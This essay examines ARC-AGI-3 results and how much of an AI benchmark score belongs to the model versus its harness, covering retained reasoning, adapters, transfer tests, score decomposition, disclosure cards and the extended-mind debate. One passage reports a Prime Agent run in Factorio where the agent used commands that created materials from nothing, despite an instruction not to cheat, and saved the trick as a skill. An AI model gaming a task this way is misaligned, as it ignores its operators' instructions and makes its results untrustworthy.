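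The best official AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reviewed 160 recordings of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Its account of GPT-5.5's failures prompted OpenAI to look more closely at how ARC Prize ran the test.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had finished the game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI examined its attempts and saw it spend a long time on each move while making little progress. They attributed much of the model's confusion to the harness, which discarded its private reasoning and old messages, leaving only its more recent moves and some brief notes.

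For example, in an invented game, a door opens only after the player touches a blue tile and then a yellow one. At move 12 the model forms this hypothesis and touches the blue tile to test it. At move 13 it can see that it touched the blue tile, but it no longer has the hypothesis unless it wrote it down. Without that note, it must come up with the hypothesis again or abandon the test halfway through.

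Bigio and Sanders reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

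The gain did not come from a bigger context window. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens and the official harness had a limit of 175,000 characters, which is nearly the same for these games because each grid cell takes about one token. OpenAI published only the combined result, so it's unclear how much each setting contributed. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and anyone can prepare for the public games. But both runs used the same model on the same games, so neither fact explains why one score was almost three times the other.

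Comparing Sol with other companies' models was harder because the scores came from different sets of games. Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% on the unpublished games five days before OpenAI's post, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), while Sol's 38.3% came from the public games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet under the official harness Sol had scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the unpublished games (7.8%), so a score on one set is a poor guide to a score on the other.

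According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older API that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the two companies' models would have run under different conditions in the same harness.

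### Astra's twelve runs

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it on the unpublished games in both the Standard harness, which relies on the model's own notes, and the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. It ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
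| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at maximum effort, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at high effort. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 99.9% and 98.6% in the adapter could easily be chance.

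Reasoning effort mattered much more in the Standard harness, where scores varied by 45 points, than in the adapter, where they varied by 3. This makes sense because a model in the Standard harness loses its reasoning after each move and has to redo much of it.

The adapter was also cheaper in every row, by a third at maximum effort and by more than half at most other settings. ARC Prize found that in the 167 cases, across the public and unpublished games, where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster.

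The adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, and the gain would have to come from how it handles the rest of the history. Retained reasoning may therefore matter less for Astra than the argument over discarded thoughts suggests.

Under the Standard harness, a model's score depends partly on its notes. Astra developed a shorthand for them. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a set order. Others recorded the coordinates of the controls, or the player's position and the direction it was facing. ARC Prize found these notes unusually precise and dense compared with other models' notes. Even so, Astra could later use only what it had written down or could work out again from the record of its moves.

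Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. But Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now sees an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which the leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If that also holds for the Standard runs, Astra lost most of its points there because it failed to finish levels, rather than because it finished them slowly.

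### Did the Standard harness change after July?

Sol's 7.8% in July and Astra's 62.7% in September both come from ARC Prize's official harness, but the comparison is fair only if the harness stayed the same. ARC Prize had already revised it once. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a set of ARC Prize posts from before GPT-5.6's release, announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited the model to carry context forward with each action. GPT-5.5's 0.43% predates that change, but Sol's and Astra's scores came after it, so both models should have been invited to keep notes.

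The harness's main rule also seems to be the same. According to OpenAI, the July harness kept past moves and brief notes but not private reasoning. In the setup ARC Prize described in September, the model likewise decides what to preserve in its visible notes.

It's less clear whether the model kept its old notes. In July the harness dropped the oldest messages when the history got long, which would have removed any notes in them that the model hadn't repeated. In September ARC Prize wrote that the notes stay with the model "throughout the environment", which could mean that ARC Prize had changed the rule or only that models copy their notes forward as they play. The code is public, so comparing the versions would answer the question.

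Spending limits may also have differed. After the Opus 4.8 run went over ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, ARC Prize said it would cap the cost of each game from then on. Its testing policy still limits a run to $10,000, yet all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. If ARC Prize held Sol to a tighter budget, Sol may have had to stop some games early. A harness that makes a model rethink the game on every move would use up a budget quickly.

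None of this is likely to account for most of a 55-point rise. But Sol gained 25 points from two settings, so it is risky to assume the official harness has stayed the same unless ARC Prize states that it has.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

Many readers first saw Astra's result as a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, which compares Sol in the Standard harness with Astra in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the mistake and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. Others had given both of Astra's scores from the start, including Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and Willison, who added that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result to compare.

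Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% is misleading because Sol used the Standard harness and Astra used the adapter. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points appear only when Astra switches to the adapter, which would probably have helped Sol too.

But TNW's headline goes too far the other way, because the adapter can't produce a near-perfect score on its own. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features. TNW also argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But the same article notes that any developer can turn on the features the adapter uses, and OpenAI builds them into ChatGPT and Codex, so customers can buy something very close to the system ARC Prize tested.

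According to TNW, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and then published 99.99%. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's table gives 62.7%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Their criticism concerned OpenAI's launch figures in general, several of which changed after publication. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published all twelve results on launch day.

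### Scores since September

ARC Prize now reports and labels both conditions. It explains the two harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and the official testing policy covers both. Other companies' models can also use the Provider Adapter, so later tests allow comparison between companies. In the table below, the Standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The adapter scores for these models match the ones in ARC Prize's *Results*, rounded to a tenth.

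| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

Faisal doesn't give an adapter score for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists only one figure for the model, 97.7%. That is far above the Standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

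The models' ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads without it by almost 11 points. With the adapter, the best models score too close to 100% for the results to distinguish them much, whereas their Standard scores range from 50% to 81%. Only the strongest models score near 100%. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, at 2.8%.

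ARC Prize's *Results* puts its figures in a single column, which makes it easy to repeat the September mistake. Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness is in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100% from the adapter, so a graph of progress drawn from that column would mix two tests.

The December results also included a contest for outside teams, who build systems specifically for the benchmark that run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. According to Faisal, the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed, and ARC Prize plans a successor test for early 2027 that will require systems to come up with new ideas.

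### Should a test let the player remember its reasoning?

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its maker designed for it. ARC Prize also says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. ARC Prize wants to avoid false alarms about progress towards AGI, and a minimal harness makes it less likely that the software's abilities will be mistaken for the model's.

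OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings, so testers should choose the settings that people use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as part of the conversation and deploys them the same way. It argues that deleting the reasoning after each move tests the model under settings it wasn't trained for and that ChatGPT users never encounter.

These positions are compatible if the aim is only to compare models. They conflict when the score is also used to compare models with people, because the human testers kept their reasoning from one move to the next. A tester who formed a theory about the blue tile at move 12 still had it at move 13. The Standard harness therefore gives humans an advantage, which falls short of ARC Prize's own aim of equal conditions for humans and AI. If ARC Prize had made its testers forget their thinking after every move and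 left them only a list of moves and their own notes, the median number of actions would surely have been higher, and fewer people would have finished.

The adapter doesn't copy human memory exactly either. A model can keep its earlier reasoning word for word, while a person forgets some of it, and ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. Compaction gives the model something like a written summary of the game so far. But the Standard harness also provides written notes and a record of past moves, so the model has this advantage in both conditions. ARC Prize could measure how much it matters by giving a new group of people a notepad.

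Unlike a search engine or a maze-solving program, retained reasoning brings in nothing from outside the model. The model wrote the text itself, and the harness just leaves it in the context window, which even a bare model can use. A better objection is that ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning. Testers have to rely on the company's word about what its servers keep between moves, while anyone can read the notes in a Standard run.

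The adapter score is better for comparisons with people, although it may slightly overstate the model's ability. The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it can preserve its understanding only in notes, a restriction the human testers never faced. Playing well this way is a useful ability for an AI, since agents on long projects depend on notes to continue from one session to the next. But a model can lack this ability and still be excellent at working out unfamiliar games.

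The Standard harness is neutral between models only in that they all get the same interface. Switching to the adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and Fable 5.2's by 16. Fable may have gained less because it is better at taking notes, or because its training suited the Standard interface better. We can't tell which from the scores. A company that wants to lead the Standard ranking now has a reason to train its models for that interface.

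### Was it AGI?

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era, and TNW attributes that claim to the 99.9% score. OpenAI's announcement included a statement from ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result a step change, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The harness is only a small part of that disagreement, because ARC Prize had both scores when it declined to call Astra an AGI. Its main reason is the scope of the test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real-world work often has none of these features, so a system could master every such game and still fail at a job whose goal is vague or changes halfway through.

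ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency part if efficiency is measured in moves, but not if it is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost roughly $315 a game, assuming the unpublished set still had the 55 games it had when ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. That is about 25 times as much, although the price of running models tends to fall quickly.

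The Standard score is a further reason for doubt only if one accepts ARC Prize's view that an AGI should succeed under minimal conditions. Even then, it's unclear what score would count as success. The average human tester, with an intact memory, scored an estimated 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% without an intact memory on a set that ARC Prize considers easier, which may not be far from what an ordinary person would score.

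OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which puzzle games don't test. EconoTimes (2026) noted in an October report on the two scores that the company gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis looked at a wider range of abilities. According to TNW, it gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, but Astra did better on long office projects and worse on a set of tasks weighted by their economic value.

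## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to its harness?

Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and ARC Prize left the puzzle-solving to the model in both. Other harnesses come with strategies, ready-made programs or pages of advice. When a model does well in one of these, some of the credit may belong to the people who wrote the harness.

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can supply the skill themselves, by building in what they know about the task or by training the system on enough examples of it. A chess program can beat every human player while containing only the knowledge its programmers needed for chess. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates the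 idea, requiring that the problems be ones nobody designed or trained the system to solve.

### What a hand-built harness adds

*ARC-AGI-3* applies the argument to harnesses. To show how far a harness can go, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players, so its score doesn't measure any model's ability. Human knowledge can also raise a score more subtly, when a harness's developers have studied the games or write in strategies that suit this kind of game. ARC Prize says it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" such a system.

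ARC Prize's main evidence comes from an experiment it ran before the benchmark launched. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that a harness's success on games its designers know doesn't carry over to other games.

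The two examples don't quite support that. The jump to 97.1% on TR87 was a gain on an unseen game, since the researchers had worked on three other games. The Duke harness contained no solution to TR87. It let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves, which is useful in many games. BP35 may have been too hard for the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the newer Opus 4.8 in four setups. It never scored above 8.8% on BP35, while its score on TR87 ranged from 0.6% to 100%. The Duke experiment does show that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, so a gain on a few games is a poor guide to the rest.

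Some harnesses carry over to new models but not to new kinds of task. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the company Poetiq built a harness that makes a model refine its answer repeatedly. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5. But Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement harnesses they had seen by then as domain-specific.

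### Harnesses that leave the work to the model

Several newer harnesses give the model general equipment and let it write the parts that solve the task.

Continual Harness, first used for Pokémon games, lets a model save memories, write small programs called skills, start helper agents and rewrite its own instructions while it plays. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54% with it on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, at a cost of $774. The same model scored 8.25% in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, at a cost of $5,674. In Continual Harness, 62% of the model's moves came from skills it had saved, whereas in Hermes it kept writing similar programs from scratch and discarding them.

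Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but it needed 15.3 times as many moves as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so a level finished at 1.48 times the baseline scores 46% and one finished at 15.3 times scores 0.4%. Different stopping rules may account for part of the difference, because Continual Harness stopped trying a level after five times the human number of moves, while Hermes could continue.

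The model wrote the skills, but people wrote the system for saving and revising them. They also made three changes to adapt the design from Pokémon to ARC-AGI-3, such as revising the saved material whenever the model finished a level or lost. Karten reports no result on the unpublished games.

Prime Agent, from the company Prime Intellect, includes Continual Harness and adds a Python session that stays open for the whole task. The model can store data there, run programs and send subtasks to copies of itself. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%, with the model devising the strategy. The paper also says that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness, though people have quoted it as if it did. The researchers used published scores as the reference because their own runs in the companies' harnesses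 fell short of them. The 30% matches Claude Opus 5's score on the unpublished games. If that is its source, the comparison changes the games as well as the harness.

On other tasks, the gains were small when the model already had a good harness. Claude Opus 5 scored higher in Prime Agent than in Claude Code on six of nine tests involving long documents, long instructions and long programming jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher in Prime Agent than in Codex on six, and most of the margins for both models were narrow. GLM-5.2, whose comparison harness wasn't built by its maker, scored higher in Prime Agent on eight, rising from 0.42 to 0.70 on one of them. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the choice of harness hardly affected the results.

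The Duke researchers later published a simpler harness, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and measured what each part contributed. PRO-LONG adds a complete log of every move and board to an ordinary coding agent. The harness writes the log, and the model has to write the code that searches it. On the public games, the agent scored an average of 18.0 points higher with the log than without it.

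With GPT-5.5, an agent that had the log but could only read files scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing files to 41.2%. An agent with all of those tools but no log scored 24.0%, so the gain came from having both the log and the ability to run code.

PRO-LONG has about 30 lines of human-written instructions, including some hints about ARC-AGI-3: a rising score means a cleared level, most games limit the number of steps, and it may help to split the board into connected shapes and guess what each one is. A rival harness with about 600 lines of instructions telling the agent to build a simulator of each game scored 45.1% with the same model. In the game M0R0, the model in PRO-LONG wrote a simulator without being asked, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%.

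Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves. Over five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without. The log therefore helped in a second, very different game, although the hints had to be replaced with advice about NetHack.

ARC Prize gave no score for the PRO-LONG runs in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own solvers, so we can't tell how much the solvers helped. Astra probably didn't need them, since it almost solved the unpublished games in the Provider Adapter without a code interpreter.

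Contest results on hidden games also favour light harnesses. In June 2026 Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. The third-placed entry scored best with its extra components switched off, and its author warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

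### Two tests for giving credit

To find out whether a harness contains its designers' knowledge of a test, evaluators can run a *transfer test*, in which they freeze the harness and use it on tasks the designers have never seen. If the harness still raises the model's score, it is useful in general; if it doesn't, the original gain came from knowing the old tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues had a model revise its harness over several rounds using 45 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used another 10 tasks to pick the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, the score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

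They also checked how much of a harness's apparent gain comes from having several tries. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the revised harness raised the average from 67.6% to 69.7%. With the original harness, trying each task five times and keeping any answer that passed the task's checks gave 82.0%.

The other test, called the *rebuild test* here, is to give the model general tools, such as files and a code interpreter, and see whether it builds an equivalent harness by itself. If it does, a ready-made harness saves time and money but doesn't supply an ability the model lacks.

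Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a plain visual harness for the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and it scored 43.3%. When it could also write its own memories, skills and tools during each game, it scored 77.5% and did better on 19 of the 25 games. With memories alone, it scored 59.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. The models wrote tools to compare consecutive frames and mark routes they had tried.

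A harness that a model builds for one game would fail the transfer test, because nobody expects it to work in another. That shouldn't count against the model, which built a new harness for each game and so carried over the ability to build them. The transfer test therefore makes sense for whatever people wrote before testing began, and the rebuild test shows how much of that the model needed.

| Harness | What people supplied | What the model wrote | Gain on tasks new to the designers |
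|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's replay program | Every move | Nothing | None possible |
| Duke harness | Code access to past moves | Searches of its history | Large on TR87, none on BP35 |
| Poetiq | A loop for refining puzzle answers | The answers | Held on unpublished puzzles of the same kind |
| Continual Harness | A system for saving and revising | Skills and memories | Reported on public games only |
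| Prime Agent | Persistent Python, helper agents, a prompt | Programs and strategy | Mostly small on other tasks |
| PRO-LONG | A full log and short hints | Searches and simulators | Held in NetHack, with new hints |
| Revised Terminal-Bench harness | A starting harness | The revisions | None on average |

Someone still has to check what the model wrote. In one Prime Agent run of the factory-building game Factorio, the agent found commands that created materials out of nothing, used them despite an instruction not to cheat, and saved the trick as a skill. The skill was the model's own work, but a score that depended on it would have been a poor measure of the model's ability to build factories.

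A general technique may also move from the harness into the model. Much of what a bare model does in 2026 would have counted as part of the harness in 2022. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It began as a prompting method that researchers at Google tried on GPT-3 and other existing models, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1.

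### Splitting a score into parts

The two tests help decide whether to credit the model or its harness, but they don't measure how many points each contributes. To measure that, a tester has to run several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks.

Write S(*m*, *h*) for the score of model *m* in harness *h*, and μ for the average of all the scores in the grid.

- The **model effect** α(*m*) is the model's average over all the harnesses, minus μ.
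- The **harness effect** β(*h*) is the harness's average over all the models, minus μ.
- The **interaction** γ(*m*, *h*) is whatever is left: S(*m*, *h*) − μ − α(*m*) − β(*h*).

Every score is then the sum μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*) + γ(*m*, *h*). *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, uses these definitions and adds a term for the variation between repeated runs.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, published a grid large enough to try this on. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 pieces of simulated office and software work. A program scored the finished files, giving credit for each part done correctly and nothing at all if the agent broke a safety rule. Here are three of the models in three of the harnesses:

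| | Claude Code | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| **Average** | 66.8 | 69.8 | 68.2 | **68.3** |

Kimi-K3 averages 65.6 against an overall average of 68.3, so its model effect is −2.7. Claude Code averages 66.8, so its harness effect is −1.5. If the two effects were simply additive, Kimi-K3 in Claude Code would score 68.3 − 2.7 − 1.5 = 64.1. It scored 60.0, so the interaction is −4.1. This loss is specific to the pairing and is larger than either the model effect or the harness effect. In OpenCode, Kimi-K3 scored 2.3 points higher than adding the effects would give.

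Summing the squared effects over a whole grid shows how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The table below gives the results for the full Harness-Bench grid, the same grid without the two models that the researchers ran on their own machines, and a smaller grid from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The smaller grid has three models and three harnesses on 100 programming tasks.

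| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-Bench, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Harness-Bench, eight models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Three models, three harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid. The two locally run models scored far below the others, so including them makes the choice of model look more important. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead picked three models that were close together on a public ranking, and harnesses that ranged from a bare minimum to one with self-checks, error recovery and the ability to return to an earlier state. Those choices made a large harness share almost inevitable, and they say their ratio isn't universal.

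The split between model and harness depends on where their interaction is counted. *MedicalHarness* counts it toward the harness, which gives the harness 69% of the variation in the eight-model grid and the model 31%. Counting it toward the model instead raises the model's share to 72%. Neither choice is more correct, since the interaction exists only when a particular model runs in a particular harness. When the interaction is large, there is no exact answer to how much of a score belongs to the model, but a tester can still answer narrower questions, such as how far the score would move if the same model ran in a different harness.

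Chance also inflates the interaction, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once and luck in a single run is counted as part of it. They found that stronger models varied less from one harness to another, which suggests that the harness may matter less as models improve. But the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks still varied by 9 percentage points across harnesses, even though it had the highest average and one of the steadier scores.

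### Do rankings change?

Model rankings do change with the harness, though not always by enough to matter. In the grid above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code and lost to it by 3.0 in OpenClaw. The order was steadier at the top, where GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the full grid's seven harnesses. No single harness was best for all ten models.

In the smaller grid, each of the three models came first in one of the three harnesses, but the lead in the middle harness was a single success. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 there by 59.0% to 58.5% over two runs of 100 tasks.

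Better evidence comes from *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), which ran every combination of model and harness four times on up to six benchmarks. On 45 real software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36.1% in Codex and MiniMax M3 solved 30.6%. In OpenCode, DeepSeek fell to 32.2% while MiniMax rose to 62.8%. Because the ranking reversed, a buyer who saw results from only one harness could easily pick the wrong model for the other.

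The harness's effect also varied widely by task. On long planning problems, MiniMax scored 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in a harness called Pi. On simulated customer service tasks, its scores in all four harnesses were within six points of each other.

By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pools results from many agent benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. This is a useful corrective, because most people choosing an agent choose among models of very different strength. But its statistical model has terms for each model and each harness, and none for their interaction. If a harness raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, its average effect is zero, and this method would miss it.

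The benefit of a specialised harness can also be mistaken for a difference between models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models under common conditions, ran one set of programming tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, and with a general harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Sonnet did better under both harnesses, but comparing its 34% with GPT-5's 46% would make GPT-5 look like the stronger model.

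### What a result should disclose

Evaluators should report the harness and its version with each result, and whether the harness's developers had seen the tasks or similar ones. Without that information, nobody can tell what the transfer test would mean for the score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for every published score. It covers the computer environment and its limits, the tools and their error messages, how the harness handles a long history, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks the work, and what the agent has permission to do.

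They would accept two kinds of comparison between models. In one, every model runs in the same harness. In the other, the tester runs at least two models in each of at least two harnesses and reports the score for every combination. The second is more expensive, but it shows whether a harness suits one model better than another, as ARC Prize's Standard harness may do.

The disclosure should include the number of attempts as well as the settings, because even minor settings can change a score substantially. On the software bugs, MiniMax in OpenCode solved 62.8% on an average run, but 82.2% if a bug counted as solved when any of four runs fixed it. PRO-LONG scored 41.2% with GPT-5.5, but 60.1% when the researchers kept the best of five runs for each game. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but comparing one system's best-of-five score with another's average would be misleading.

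Reporting how runs ended also helps. On a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4% in OpenCode and 12.0% in Codex. A reader who saw only the Codex score would probably blame the model. All the Codex runs finished normally, so a tester checking only for crashes would have found nothing wrong. In Pi, where it scored 11.9%, the model's reasoning included a planned action that it never took in 40.5% of attempts. Those attempts scored almost the same as the others, so the missing actions don't seem to explain the gap, and its cause remains unclear.

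A harness can raise a score by spending more money, but extra spending doesn't always help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw in Yao and colleagues' tests but completed fewer tasks in full. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, PRO-LONG reached 97.4% with Claude Fable 5 for about $1,750. A more elaborate harness, Schema, reached 99.0% for at least $6,447, excluding discarded attempts. Readers need both prices to judge whether the extra 1.6 points are worth it for their purpose.

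Anyone reporting a score relative to people also needs to describe the conditions under which those people worked. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game once, with no instructions or tools, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. Players earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved. ARC Prize excluded a few participants who had rushed through the games. At launch, it limited the AI systems by moves rather than time, stopping them after five times the human number of moves on a level.

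## Is a tool part of the mind that uses it?

Dividing a score between a model and its harness assumes that the two can be separated. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether a person's mind can be similarly separated from the tools they use.

Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of a person's thinking can happen outside the head. They imagine someone looking at shapes on a screen and judging whether each would fit into a socket. The person could rotate a shape mentally, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, someday, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work thinking. The button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it sits outside the skull. That difference can't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether being inside the skull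 matters.

Tetris players can turn a piece with a button or in their heads. Using the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select it, while turning the piece mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a piece will fit, not just to put it in place.

Clark and Chalmers conclude that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. This is the *parity principle*.

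Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs with a story about two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

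A common objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because adding a belief about her memory explains nothing.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark gives three conditions:

- The resource is reliably available, and the person typically uses it.
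- The person more or less automatically trusts what it provides.
- The information is easy to get when the person needs it.

The 1998 paper had a fourth condition, that the person consciously accepted the information at some point and that it is there as a result. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. Clark says Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind by the other three conditions. A book in someone's home library doesn't, and neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find there.

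### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", concluding that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. For example, a nerve makes a muscle contract but isn't part of the muscle.

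Adams and Aizawa say that anyone who wants to count a notebook as part of a mind first needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that such a process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, but Adams and Aizawa think the brain's representations get theirs differently.

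In a passage reproduced in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark replies that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a single part, such as a pencil or a neuron, is "cognitive". He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. He says we would count that store as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention.

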